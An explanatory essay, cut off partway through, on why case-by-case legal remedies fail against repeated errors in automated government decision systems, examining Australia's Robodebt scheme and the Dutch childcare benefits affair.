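# Enforcement for individual wrongs when an automated system repeats the same error

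## What is enforcement for individual wrongs, and what changes when one system decides every case?

Enforcement for individual wrongs is the usual way legal systems correct bad decisions about people. An injured person complains, appeals or sues, and a reviewer, judge or regulator examines that person's case and remedies the wrong if the grievance is sound. Supervision that acts mainly when an affected person comes forward is called complaint-driven oversight. It normally leads to an individual remedy, which is a correction or payment that settles only that person's case. A system-level remedy changes, stops or repairs a system for everyone it affects.

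Enforcement for individual wrongs suits mistakes that vary from one official to the next. Whether it suits software is less clear. A welfare department or a bank can now decide every case with one rule or statistical model, and if that rule or model is wrong, it repeats the same mistake wherever it applies. Two of the best-known examples are Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded repayment of welfare debts calculated with an unlawful formula, and the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authority reclaimed whole years of benefit over partial shortfalls.

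### From a wrong notice to a remedy

Suppose a woman in Australia once drew a student allowance while working part-time. Years later, she receives a letter demanding A$2,000 in overpaid benefits, an amount that a program calculated incorrectly from her records.

She starts with Services Australia, the agency that sent the letter, which pays benefits under the name Centrelink. Under the staff instructions in its *First contact about a decision and the internal review process*, she can send in new information, ask an experienced officer to explain the decision, or apply for a formal review by a senior official who had no part in the decision. Staff must not record a formal review unless the customer has applied for one. If the review officer agrees with her, only her debt changes.

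If the officer disagrees with her, she can go to the Administrative Review Tribunal for merits review, a fresh look at whether the decision was the right one. According to the tribunal's *We can review a range of decisions made by Services Australia*, the first review is free, but the tribunal will not take her case until the agency has finished its internal review. Hall & Wilcox's *Decision-making powers in the Administrative Review Tribunal*, a law firm summary, says the tribunal can affirm the decision, vary it, or revoke it and either substitute its own or send the matter back. It cannot investigate a complaint about Centrelink, consider compensation for defective administration or change the law. Its order binds the agency on her debt.

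Either side can ask for a second tribunal review, then appeal to the Federal Court, and from there, with leave, to the High Court. The Federal Court considers only questions of law, and according to the Queensland Law Handbook, an appeal there is not free, unlike the earlier steps. The cost is a serious deterrent in a dispute over A$2,000. Yet her case could help other people most in court, because the court's reading of the statute, unlike its order on her debt, applies to everyone whose benefit depends on the same words.

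Two other bodies are outside this ladder. The Commonwealth Ombudsman takes complaints about public agencies but does not investigate every one. The Ombudsman's *Services Australia* explains that the office can recommend a better way of doing things but cannot direct the agency to act or to change a decision. The Ombudsman can also open an own-motion investigation, which needs no complaint, into serious and systemic problems. That investigation ends in a non-binding report.

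The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), has stronger powers but covers a narrower field. If the wrong figure came from mishandling of her personal information, she can complain there. According to OAIC's *Privacy complaint handling process*, the regulator can investigate or decline to, accept a court-enforceable undertaking, or make a determination against the agency and go to court to enforce it. OAIC's *Determinations* adds that the regulator can reach the same outcomes after an investigation that the Commissioner opens on their own initiative.

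So the woman has to start nearly everything herself. Only two outside bodies can begin without her: the ombudsman, who cannot order anything, and the privacy regulator, which deals with personal information and not with whether she owes the money. The agency can reopen her file on its own authority, but it made the mistake.

### Identical and scattered errors

Identical harms are injuries to many people that come from the same faulty rule, data source or model. Scattered harms may be just as numerous, but each has its own cause. Australian law has a related idea, the "systemic issue". In *Identifying and notifying systemic issues*, the tribunal's president, Emilios Kyrou (2026), takes it to mean an issue that is common to a number of decisions, harms the people affected, and arises from an agency's repeated use of a policy, procedure or reading of the law. The idea is wider than identical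 harms, because Kyrou's guidance to staff includes regular delay and regular failure to give people a fair hearing. For example, a department where a thousand officials are slow, each for a different reason, has a systemic issue, but the delays are not identical harms.

Suppose an agency has 1,000 officials who each decide 1,000 cases a year and err at random in 2 per cent of them, one by misreading a payslip, another by overlooking a letter. Each official makes about 20 mistakes, and the agency makes 20,000. Now suppose the agency replaces the officials with a program that applies a single rule, and the rule gives the wrong answer in 2 per cent of the same million cases, say for people whose earnings vary from fortnight to fortnight. The program also makes 20,000 mistakes, but they all come from the same error in the rule.

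An auditor who pulls files at random and works out the right answer from scratch does equally well in both agencies. A sample of 149 files gives a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one mistake, since 1 − 0.98^149 ≈ 0.95. The gap opens when the check is merely a repeat of the decision. Give the million files to a second set of officials who err independently at the same rate, and both sets will get the same file wrong in only 0.02 × 0.02 of cases, or 400 in a million. In the other 19,600 the second answer differs from the first, and somebody has a reason to look. Run the rule a second time and the output is the same 20,000 wrong answers, with no disagreement anywhere. (Real officials share training and habits, so their errors are never fully independent, but they are a good deal more independent than two runs of one program.)

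The people affected also have difficulty noticing a repeated error. Two neighbours in the same position may receive different answers from human officials, compare letters and conclude that one is wrong. When an automated rule decides both cases, the letters agree and so look correct. But a welfare adviser who meets a dozen clients with uneven earnings and the same odd debt may guess the cause, which would be impossible with a dozen unrelated errors. A repeated error is therefore harder to spot from a single case but easier to spot across many, if someone is looking. The Administrative Review Tribunal's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) records that the tribunal's predecessor, which heard these cases until October 2024, had no formal mechanism for identifying and reporting such patterns.

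The evidence needed also differs. Proving 20,000 scattered mistakes takes 20,000 inquiries into payslips and file notes, while proving that the rule is wrong takes one good argument about the rule and a list of the people the agency applied it to. The woman with the letter has her own payslips but not the rule. She can win with the payslips alone, because the reviewer accepts her figures and cancels the debt without asking how the program calculated it. The rule stays in force, and the other 19,999 errors remain.

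To find and repair every scattered mistake, an agency must reread all million files, which takes a million hours at an hour each. An agency with a faulty rule can correct the rule once and rerun it overnight, if it has the data the correct rule needs. Often it doesn't, because the shortcut that made the rule wrong may have been a way to do without that data.

### Swamped, or settled at a stroke

A repeated error could overwhelm bodies that decide cases one at a time if many of the people affected complained. Kyrou says the tribunal finalises over 65,000 cases a year, under more than 400 legislative instruments. If all 20,000 people in the example applied, one faulty rule would take up nearly a third of a year's work, and one member after another would hear the same argument. In practice few people complain, so the tribunal avoids the extra work but most of the errors go uncorrected.

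The other expectation is that mass errors by a machine are easier to correct than one-off errors. Because the mistake is the same every time, a single correct finding could settle every case at once, whereas a finding about one misread payslip could settle only that case.

Two recent Australian disputes show what can keep a finding in one case from helping everyone else affected. In the first, a woman named McNair, who represented herself, challenged the tax office's automatic practice of keeping people's income tax refunds to pay off benefit debts. As Accountants Daily's *Taxpayer's fight with the ATO highlights systemic issues with automated offsets* reports, the tax commissioner refunded her A$4,660 in June 2025 and expected her to withdraw. She refused because she wanted to spare others the same trouble. In October the tribunal dismissed her application because it had no jurisdiction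 over the offset. The refund had nearly ended the case before anyone examined the cause, and the tribunal then could not rule on it. Kyrou recounts that the problem came to light because a member of the tribunal's registry staff had noticed a run of similar cases and reported them, which led to a formal notice to the government and, in November 2025, to an inquiry that was still going on in July 2026.

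The second dispute was a test case, a proceeding that the parties use to settle a legal question many other people share. It concerned a provision that counted a benefit recipient's income in the fortnight in which it was "first earned, derived or received". Pay periods and benefit fortnights rarely line up, and for old debts the department often knew when money had arrived but not when the person had earned it. The dispute did not involve income averaging, the Robodebt method of spreading a year's income evenly over its fortnights. *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2024* (Kyrou, 2024) describes the case, which was about a debt owed by Matthew Chaplin, a former youth allowance recipient. In August 2024 a panel of three rejected both Chaplin's reading and the department's, and adopted a third. Chaplin's debt under the new reading was A$806.16, the same amount the department had calculated,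 but for other people the reading itself was what mattered. Chaplin appealed. The department paused other people's cases, but when someone with a compelling reason asked for a decision, it still applied its own interpretation.

The Administrative Review Council, which monitors the federal system of administrative law, responded to that conduct in June 2026 with its *Statement of Position on Agency Implementation of Court and Tribunal Decisions*. The Council's position is that an agency must obey the order in the particular case and apply the tribunal's or court's reading of the law to later cases. An agency that disagrees may appeal, seek a stay, or pause the affected cases. The statement is the strongest official support for the second expectation. The High Court then upheld the department's reading, also in 2026. Had the department applied the tribunal's view to every debt at once, it would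 have repeated the tribunal's mistake in every file. A single finding can correct thousands of cases only if it is right and the agency applies it to them. Pausing the affected cases avoids both ignoring a correct ruling and spreading a wrong one, but people wait longer for an answer.

### Many decisions on one algorithm

Economists and computer scientists have studied a related situation, in which many separate decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. This "algorithmic monoculture" takes its name from farming, where one pathogen can destroy a uniform crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even without a shock of that kind, which is the more familiar worry.

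In their model two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or buy a ranking from a single vendor, whose algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the best remaining person on its list. If both use the vendor, the second firm must take the runner-up on a list whose errors it shares with the first. If the second firm has its own list of equal accuracy, π, while the first hires from a list σ, it does better on average whenever

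E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0,

that is, whenever the top name on a list is still worth more on average than the second name even though the other list has a different top name. Independence has a value of its own, over and above accuracy. Kleinberg and Raghavan then raise the algorithm's accuracy until each firm is just indifferent between the two methods. Slightly above that point both firms choose the algorithm, and yet their combined hires are worse than if both had kept their human evaluators. The reason is a second condition of the model: a firm that hires second gets a better candidate when its rival has used the less accurate method.

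Later work gives less cause for concern about the welfare loss from monoculture. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on that loss for a hiring market with shared advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets.

Neither result transfers directly to a debt notice, because people with debts are not competing for a place. The value of an independent second judgement does carry over, and the repeat check in the million-case example lacked that independence. Both papers also measure totals, which can hide who bears the errors. Kleinberg and Raghavan acknowledge the separate danger that an applicant whom the shared algorithm scores poorly will be rejected everywhere, and *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) examines that danger. If the agency in the example assesses each person ten times and its officials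 err at random, a person has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one wrong decision and practically no chance of ten. Under the faulty rule, 98 per cent of people get no wrong decisions and 2 per cent get ten. A job applicant may find an employer with different software, but a benefit claimant has only one welfare agency.

### Three kinds of automated system

How far one finding can reach also depends on the type of system. The simplest type is a fixed formula, a rule that people wrote and a computer applies, as in the automatic seizure of tax refunds. A lawyer can read the formula and argue, without statistics, that it conflicts with the statute. If the argument succeeds, it applies to everyone subject to the formula.

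A statistical model that selects people for checks scores each file for risk, and officials investigate the highest-scoring files and make the decisions themselves. The harm may then lie in the selection rather than in the decisions. Suppose there are two groups of 100,000 people, and 5 per cent of each group have received too much benefit. The model sends 40 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second for checks, and within each group it picks no better than chance. Officials will find about 2,000 debts in the first group and 500 in the second. Each debt is correct, so no appeal against it can succeed, and the unfairness lies only in the difference between the groups. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, made the general point that bias may become apparent only across all users, so individual challenges will not reveal it.

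The third kind is a model that makes the decision, such as a credit-scoring system that refuses a loan. Its errors share a source, but the people affected may have nothing visible in common, and there is no written clause for a court to strike out. Edwards and Veale observe that a refused applicant cannot easily tell whether someone entered her data wrongly, let alone prove discrimination. Whether a model selects or decides also matters in law. Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to human intervention only where a decision is "solely" automated. Writing in 2018, Edwards and Veale thought that very few important systems met that test, because a human nearly always has some part in the process, often a nominal one. A French law of 2016 goes further for public bodies and covers algorithms that only contribute to a decision.

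Trained models add another mismatch, because the fault originates in data about whole groups of people but the remedy goes to an individual who can prove a personal injury. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) trace this mismatch, mainly through American courts, in *A relationship and not a thing*. Their example is Robert Williams, whom the Detroit police falsely arrested after using facial recognition. He sued for compensation and for changes in how the police use the technology, and could seek either only because the police had arrested the wrong man. Metcalf and colleagues found no legal route by which anyone could have demanded that the developers discard the biased training data.

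## Why did tribunals, courts and the ombudsman not stop Robodebt?

Robodebt applied a fixed formula, and a single legal finding should correct that type of system most easily. Government lawyers described its flaw before it began in 2015. A tribunal member ruled against it in March 2017, while the ombudsman was investigating it, but it ran until November 2019. The fullest account of those years is the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes that heard 115 witnesses.

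### How a correct benefit became a debt

For example, a student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a financial year, or A$13,000 in all, then stop work and draw a student benefit for the remaining 13. While on the benefit, she truthfully reports earning nothing and is paid the right amount. At the end of the year, her employer reports the A$13,000 to the tax office.

Robodebt compared the tax office's yearly income totals with what people had reported to Centrelink. When the two differed and the person did not explain why, the program spread the yearly total evenly across the year's fortnights. It would divide the student's A$13,000 by 26 and treat her as having earned A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no job. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, the program would calculate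 an overpayment of A$150 for each of those 13 fortnights, or A$1,950 in total. With a 10 per cent penalty added, the student would get a demand for A$2,145 when she owed nothing.

Exact employment dates from her employer could have protected her, because the program often averaged income over the period the employer had entered. They would have put the whole A$13,000 in the fortnights before she claimed. But employers did not have to give a period more precise than the financial year.

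The Social Security Act 1991 bases benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight, so that help arrives when they need it. A yearly total cannot show fortnightly earnings, as Holmes explains in the overview chapter reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). According to an official summary of the report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, averaging that total is legitimate when other evidence shows that the average reflects the person's real income, for instance when she confirms that her pay was regular. Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*, cites departmental data showing that fewer than one client in ten had a stable fortnightly income. When officials tested averaging in 2014, just over 95 per cent of the averaged debts differed from the amounts that staff worked out by hand.

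Averaging did far more damage under Robodebt than before because the department also shifted the burden of proof onto the person. Previously, a mismatch with tax records only started an inquiry. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply pay details. Under Robodebt, a mismatch led to a debt unless the person disproved it. The first round covered 866,857 mismatches, more than 40 years' work at the old rate, and the department planned for most of them to be processed online without an official's involvement.

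Disproving a debt could mean finding payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Staff deliberately left their division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots about 60 per cent of people did not respond, and the department went straight to averaging their income. It could also average the income of people who logged on and truthfully confirmed that the yearly total was correct, as the student's was. The system did not warn them that this would happen. By 27 January 2017 the online system had produced averaged debts for 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had been through it.

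Carney writes that the scheme raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people, and that the government initially had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion, but the Commission estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and wind back.

### The advice that Cabinet did not see

The Department of Human Services ran Centrelink and devised Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the legislation. When Human Services proposed the scheme in late 2014, in-house lawyers at Social Services advised that a debt calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the Act. In February 2015 officials told Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal sent to Cabinet's budget committee a month later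 did not mention averaging and stated that the way the department assessed income would not change. Cabinet approved it without any change to the law.

Two officials in the Human Services branch that came up with Robodebt misread a section of the Act, which permits averaging in particular circumstances, as permission for their own plan. The Commission found no evidence that they knew at that stage that the method was unlawful. Others knew of the contrary advice, and the Commission concluded that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, set out to mislead Cabinet.

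### Hundreds of rulings, one debt at a time

On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and part-time member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, decided an appeal against a Robodebt. He ruled that averaging was unlawful because it did not give enough evidence of what the person had earned. He decided four more cases the same way that year. Other members had been rejecting averaged debts since 2016.

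Human Services obeyed each order by collecting other evidence of that person's income and correcting their debt, but it went on averaging everyone else's income. The Social Security (Administration) Act requires the head of Social Services to apply policy with due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. Under an arrangement between the two departments, Human Services also had to refer to Social Services any ruling that involved a significant error of law or an important question of policy. Holmes concluded that the rulings against averaging met that test. If Human Services thought they were wrong, it should have referred them for appeal instead of continuing to average other people's income.

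Social Services could keep a ruling from the public by ignoring it instead of appealing. First-tier hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish the decisions, but an appeal would have gone to the second tier, where the findings would have become public. According to The Canberra Times, the Commission found that Social Services had in this way avoided the bad publicity that would have followed if people had known how many such decisions there were. Carney told ABC News (2023) that a lost appeal could have halted the scheme, and that if the department had acted on his rulings, the scheme might have harmed only a few hundred people. That estimate is too low, because 99,404 people had already received averaged debts from the online system nearly six weeks before his first decision. But the final number was more than five times as high, so acting on the ruling would still have spared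 a great many people.

Published counts of the tribunal's rulings against averaging differ. According to The Canberra Times, the first edition of the Commission's report counted 431 cases in which the tribunal declined to accept a debt because the department had calculated it by averaging, and another 114 in which it accepted averaging. Bill Shorten, the minister for government services, gave parliament the figure 424. According to the transcript in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, these were cases where the tribunal found averaging wrong for all or part of a debt. The Commission issued a corrected edition four days after the first, which may account for the difference. Neither number counts rulings that Robodebt was unlawful, because a tribunal member could reject an averaged figure as unreliable on the facts of one case without deciding whether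 the scheme was lawful.

Tribunal members rejected income averaging in about four cases out of five. The Royal Commission found that in the 114 decisions that accepted it, members had not considered the statutory provisions relevant to whether averaging was lawful. An official who read a handful of decisions could therefore have found some in the department's favour. First-tier rulings did not settle the law for anyone else, and the second tier could give an authoritative answer only if someone appealed. Recipients who won had no reason to appeal, and the department chose not to.

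The department's lawyers may not have read even the most important of these rulings. Elizabeth Bundy, who managed the appeals branch of 400 people, had not read Carney's first decision. She told the Commission that it was impossible to read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily, 2023). Her point is fair, but it is a weak reason for not reading this ruling, because her branch had summarised it. In April and May 2017 she sent summaries of Robodebt cases to the department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino. The May version included Carney's March ruling, with a note that there were no grounds for appeal. Bundy accepted in evidence that not appealing amounted to admitting that the decision was correct.

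In early 2018 another of Carney's decisions reached Renée Leon, the new head of Human Services, who asked Musolino, "Did we make an error?" Musolino said no, because the department had relied on the information it had at the time. Carney had by then left the tribunal because Cabinet declined to renew his appointment in September 2017. Holmes found too little evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. After leaving, Carney could say publicly what he had written in private rulings, and in April 2018 he published an article on why averaging was unlawful.

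The article had more effect on Social Services than the rulings did. A tribunal member relied on it in a mid-2018 decision, which Human Services referred to Social Services. Together these persuaded officials there to ask an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, for advice. In August 2018 the firm advised in draft that the department could not determine a person's benefit by averaging tax office data. Social Services paid the bill but never had the advice finalised. In the Commission's view, Allyson Essex, the official who had asked for it, "dithered" over it for months until she left. Meanwhile the department went on raising debts for more than a year.

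### Two cases in the Federal Court

A court ruling would have been much harder to ignore than a tribunal decision. In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her Robodebt. Human Services recalculated the debt within five days. In March the government's solicitors advised that averaging could not establish what Masterton owed, because her income had varied, and that no statute allowed the department to assume otherwise.

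Rather than concede the case or defend averaging before a judge, the department then used other evidence to reduce Masterton's debt to zero, hoping to end the case. The Commission called this tactic disingenuous, but did not accuse Leon, who approved it on her officials' advice, of bad faith. Courts settle disputes between the parties before them, and a person with no debt has little left to dispute. The tax commissioner's refund to McNair in 2025 had much the same effect.

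The tactic gained the department some time. The solicitors suggested seeking an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser. The department agreed, but took five months to prepare the request. In June 2019, before the request was ready, Deanna Amato brought a second case. The Commonwealth again took steps to avoid a ruling on averaging.

Amato got her ruling mainly because of timing. On 24 September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not show that a debt existed or how large it was without further evidence that the person's income had been consistent over the same periods. In October another barrister advised that Amato's circumstances were not materially different from those in the opinion and that the government had no arguable defence. The government could still have tried to settle quietly, but after the Solicitor-General's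 opinion it could not go on raising debts in the same way. According to Carney (2020), the government conceded on 18 November that it could not defend the case and abandoned the scheme the next morning.

On 27 November, the court declared that averaged tax office income information was "not capable of satisfying a decision-maker" that Amato owed a debt under the Act (orders reproduced on the law blog barnoldlaw, 2021). Both sides had agreed to the wording, so no judge heard and rejected the argument for averaging. The declaration applied only to Amato. Everyone else's position changed because of the government's decision to stop and the class action that other recipients began on the day of the announcement.

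Much depended on a second litigant, because the legality of averaging need never have come before a judge if the government had managed to satisfy everyone who sued. The government was also slow to respond to the Solicitor-General's opinion, taking eight weeks to make a public announcement. Leon did not inform the minister, Stuart Robert, until late October, and Social Services, which was responsible for the Act, did not receive the opinion until 7 November.

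### The ombudsman's investigation in 2017

The ombudsman could investigate the whole scheme without waiting for a litigant. Its 2017 inquiry was formally an own-motion investigation, but Louise Macleod, who worked on it as acting senior assistant ombudsman, told the Commission that a dramatic jump in complaints had prompted it, according to InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023). The inquiry's scope included whether the scheme complied with the legislation, the question that the tribunal cases raised.

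The Commission reconstructed what happened from emails. On 16 January 2017, officials from both departments met the ombudsman's staff. The Social Services officials knew about the 2014 legal advice but did not mention it. Their department then asked for new advice from one of the lawyers who had worked on the 2014 document. She now wrote that the department could use averaged income "as a last resort" if the recipient had not supplied anything better, but she cited no statute or case. The Commission found that a colleague had pressured her.

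On 19 February Macleod asked Social Services for the legal basis for averaging. The department sent the 2017 advice and withheld the 2014 advice, a decision the Commission found was made by Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary there. Withholding the 2014 advice might have worked, but Human Services separately gave the investigators the February 2015 briefing to Morrison, which referred to a need for new legislation. Macleod asked about the briefing, and on 1 March Social Services handed over the 2014 advice. It said the earlier concern no longer applied because Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the tax data. This was untrue, because the chance to correct the data had been part of the original plan.

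Human Services also withheld its lawyers' draft advice on averaging. The advice fell within the ombudsman's request, but Musolino took no steps to hand it over. The Commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, had stopped staff from obtaining legal advice in January because it might have exposed the scheme's unlawfulness to the ombudsman. At the hearings, lawyers showed Macleod emails and other documents she had never seen. The New Daily (2023) quoted her as saying, "It annoys the hell out of me."

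By early March 2017, the ombudsman's office had the 2014 advice, the 2017 advice that contradicted it, and the ministerial briefing. Its staff had drafted a passage on legality for the report, but Richard Glenn, the acting ombudsman, left it out. The report of April 2017 criticised the letters, the online system and the planning, but found that the program's rules accurately reflected the law and that the debts were accurate on the information available. Human Services had contributed a good deal to the text. The report also printed a letter in which Finn Pratt, the head of Social Services, gave an assurance that the scheme met legislative requirements, although he had not checked whether it did.

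The Commission said the departments' deception had thwarted one of the best chances to end the scheme. It also held, as The Canberra Times reported, that Glenn had taken none of the possible steps to have the legal question resolved, and that the unresolved question should not have stopped him from publishing the draft passage. The criticism of Glenn seems right. Investigators with two conflicting legal opinions could have reported that the government's lawyers disagreed about whether the scheme was lawful, without deciding which opinion was correct. The departments would have had great difficulty explaining that disagreement away.

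The Commission concluded that the ombudsman's investigation "did more harm than good". For the next two years, ministers and officials cited the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful when dealing with journalists, welfare groups, opposition politicians and a Senate committee that had criticised the scheme. The ombudsman cannot order an agency to act, so its influence comes mainly from what it publishes. This report helped the agency, and each new complainant had to contend with its finding that the rules were sound.

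The same thing happened two years later. In February 2019 the ombudsman, by then Michael Manthorpe, sent Human Services a draft follow-up report that raised the legality of averaging. Leon replied on 8 March that the legal position was "not uncertain" and that publishing the section could prejudice the Masterton case. Manthorpe removed the section. On 27 March Leon received the government solicitors' draft advice that Masterton would probably win on averaging. Two days later Manthorpe sent her the final text under embargo, but she did not correct what she had written.

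The privacy regulator, OAIC, had a different way to intervene, because Robodebt depended on old tax data. Under its data-matching guidelines, an agency should decide within 90 days whether to act on a match. An expert witness found that Human Services had instead kept matched data that its own 2004 protocol required it to destroy, and had used it to propose the "clean-up" of some 860,000 discrepancies. The Commission accepted her findings and thought there was a serious question whether the tax office had disclosed the data lawfully. Enforcing the data-matching rules early would have removed much of the data the scheme relied on. But the guidelines were voluntary, and Holmes listed OAIC among the bodies that had presented no hindrance to Robodebt.

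### Findings against individuals

Two sets of inquiries into the officials followed the Royal Commission. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission reported that 12 current and former public servants, including Campbell and Leon, had breached the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times.

The second inquiry concerned six people whom Holmes had referred to the new federal National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of her report. The commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes interviews and private hearings with more than 40 witnesses. The commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. In 2015 Withnell had intentionally misled officers at Social Services who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet's budget committee, and in 2017 Wilson had intentionally misled the ombudsman. The commission found no corrupt conduct by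 Campbell, Musolino, Morrison or Catherine Halbert, another senior official at Social Services. Canberra Daily reported that it attributed Morrison's failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments.

Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution as a result. The anti-corruption commission sent nothing to prosecutors because it decides on the balance of probabilities, and because key admissions it heard are not admissible in a criminal trial.

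These findings are narrower than those of 2023. Holmes had concluded that Campbell knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading and kept quiet, and that Halbert took part in misleading the ombudsman. A person can do either of those things, or breach the code of conduct, without meeting the legal definition of corruption, so the two inquiries do not directly contradict each other. Still, if only two of the six acted corruptly, something other than corruption must explain most of why the scheme lasted more than four years.

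### What honest officials would have repeated

Concealment did the most harm at the start. If the 2014 advice had gone to Cabinet, ministers would have had to ask parliament to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier. Holmes was certain that parliament and the public would have resisted. Honest officials would quite possibly have prevented this particular scheme, and an honest reply to the ombudsman in January 2017 might have ended it early.

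Even if nobody had consulted a lawyer in 2014, and everyone in both departments had sincerely shared the two officials' misreading of the Act, the debts would have been just as wrong. A recipient who appealed to the tribunal and won would have had her debt corrected, but the tribunal's reasons would have gone into an unpublished file among 13,000 others that year. The department would reasonably have decided not to spend public money on an appeal against a former student over A$2,000. If she had gone to court, an honest department would have checked her payslips, found that she owed nothing and told her at once, as a decent litigant should. The case would then have ended before a judge looked at the formula.

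The ombudsman would do somewhat better if departments were honest, because investigators would get every document they asked for. But officials who believed a mistaken legal opinion would still pass it on, and investigators would have no power to get a binding answer on the law. Glenn's decision to omit the draft passage also shows that full information is not always enough.

Rulings went unpublished, each order settled only one debt, and the department could end a lawsuit by paying up. These features of the system did not depend on anyone's dishonesty, but they made dishonesty easier. Ignoring the tribunal was easy because nobody outside could see its rulings. Hiding the 2014 advice was harder, because a single document from the other department prompted the ombudsman's staff to ask about it, and within a week Social Services had handed the advice over with a false explanation. The Commission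 treated the larger problem as one of design, concluding that a right to have one's own case reviewed could do nothing against a failure of this size. By Carney's count, only about one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal.

Carney's account of the Targeted Compliance Framework gives some evidence of what happens when the error is closer to an honest one. This largely automated system suspends or cuts the payments of jobseekers who miss their obligations. In August 2025 the ombudsman found that the government was running it contrary to law, partly because nobody had reprogrammed the software after parliament made a mandatory penalty discretionary. Carney mainly blames a lack of investment in the software. He also cites an estimate that about 310,000 people were at risk of losing their payments because the system counted a 28-day deadline from the wrong date.

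## Why did the Dutch courts and watchdogs not protect the childcare benefit parents?

For years the highest Dutch administrative court agreed with the tax authority, so parents could appeal all the way to that court and still lose. In Australia, by contrast, most tribunal members who examined averaged debts rejected them, but the department kept averaging.

The fullest account of how this happened is the Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), the report of a committee of the lower house of the Dutch parliament that questioned ministers and senior officials under oath. By the end of 2025, officials had recognised 43,753 parents as harmed, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report on the government's programme to compensate them.

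### A year's benefit for a €300 gap

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. The amount depends on the family's income and its childcare bill, and low earners get the most. Parents estimate their costs for the coming year, and the benefits department of the tax authority pays them an advance with little checking. It settles the final amount after the year ends. To keep the money, parents must be able to show how many hours of care the child had, what the provider charged, and that they paid every invoice in full, including their own contribution, the share the benefit does not cover. Until 2011 the department checked claims only after paying, sometimes five years later, because its computer system was so poor.

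The legal scholar M. Scheltema illustrated the result in 2019 with a simplified version of a real case. A parent received €10,000 in benefit towards childcare costing €11,300 a year and had to pay the other €1,300 herself. When the department checked, she could prove she had paid €11,000, including the whole benefit, but could not account for the last €300 of her own contribution. The benefit was meant to cover 10,000 ÷ 11,300, or about 88.5 per cent, of her costs. A proportional settlement would have let her keep that share of the €11,000, which is €9,735, and repay €265, but the department reclaimed the full €10,000.

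Officials applied the all-or-nothing rule even to paperwork errors, such as a missing signature. The money had usually gone to the childcare provider already. The poorest families received the largest benefits, so they generally faced the largest repayment demands.

The legislation did not require the department to set the benefit at zero when a parent had not paid her own contribution. In 2009 the department asked the state's lawyer whether it could do so. He advised that it could set a lower amount, that it had to assess each case individually, and that there was room for a proportional award, though he thought setting the benefit at zero was arguable. The department chose zero because it regarded these parents as fraudsters, and then looked to the courts to confirm its choice.

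Parliament had also left officials without a way to make exceptions. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and has a separate division that is the highest court for benefit disputes, recommended a hardship clause for distressing or unforeseen cases. The government refused, arguing that with so many payments to make, the department would have to work like a machine and exceptions would disrupt it. The *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), by the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, reports that the Council for the Judiciary had also warned that such a clause could lead to frequent appeals. Automation therefore affected these parents years before an algorithm assessed them, because lawmakers gave up discretion to keep a mass process running smoothly.

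### Fraud investigations against whole groups

In the spring of 2013, the Dutch press reported that a Bulgarian gang had collected rent and healthcare benefits using false addresses. The state secretary for finance, Frans Weekers, promised parliament stricter checks. The benefits department received €25 million a year for these checks, on condition that it saved the same amount by reducing mistaken payments. That summer, the tax authority set up a team known by its Dutch initials, CAF, to find organisers of fraud, such as dishonest childcare agencies.

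In practice, the department pursued agencies it suspected by acting against their customers. It could stop the benefit of every parent who used such an agency and then check them all with extreme strictness. Senior officials assumed that 80 per cent of such a group were at fault and 20 per cent innocent. The Tweede Kamer committee found no figures to support that ratio.

The best-documented investigation, CAF 11, concerned a childminding agency with 232 client families. The Nationale ombudsman's *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2017) ("No power play but fair play") describes what happened. In November 2013 inspectors visited 20 childminders, found missing or inconsistent timesheets at many of them, and advised the department to invite each parent to show their papers. In July 2014, before it had looked at those papers, the department decided to stop all the families' benefits from 1 September.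 In August it confirmed to parents that they were entitled to the benefit for January to August. That autumn it reclaimed the benefit for those eight months.

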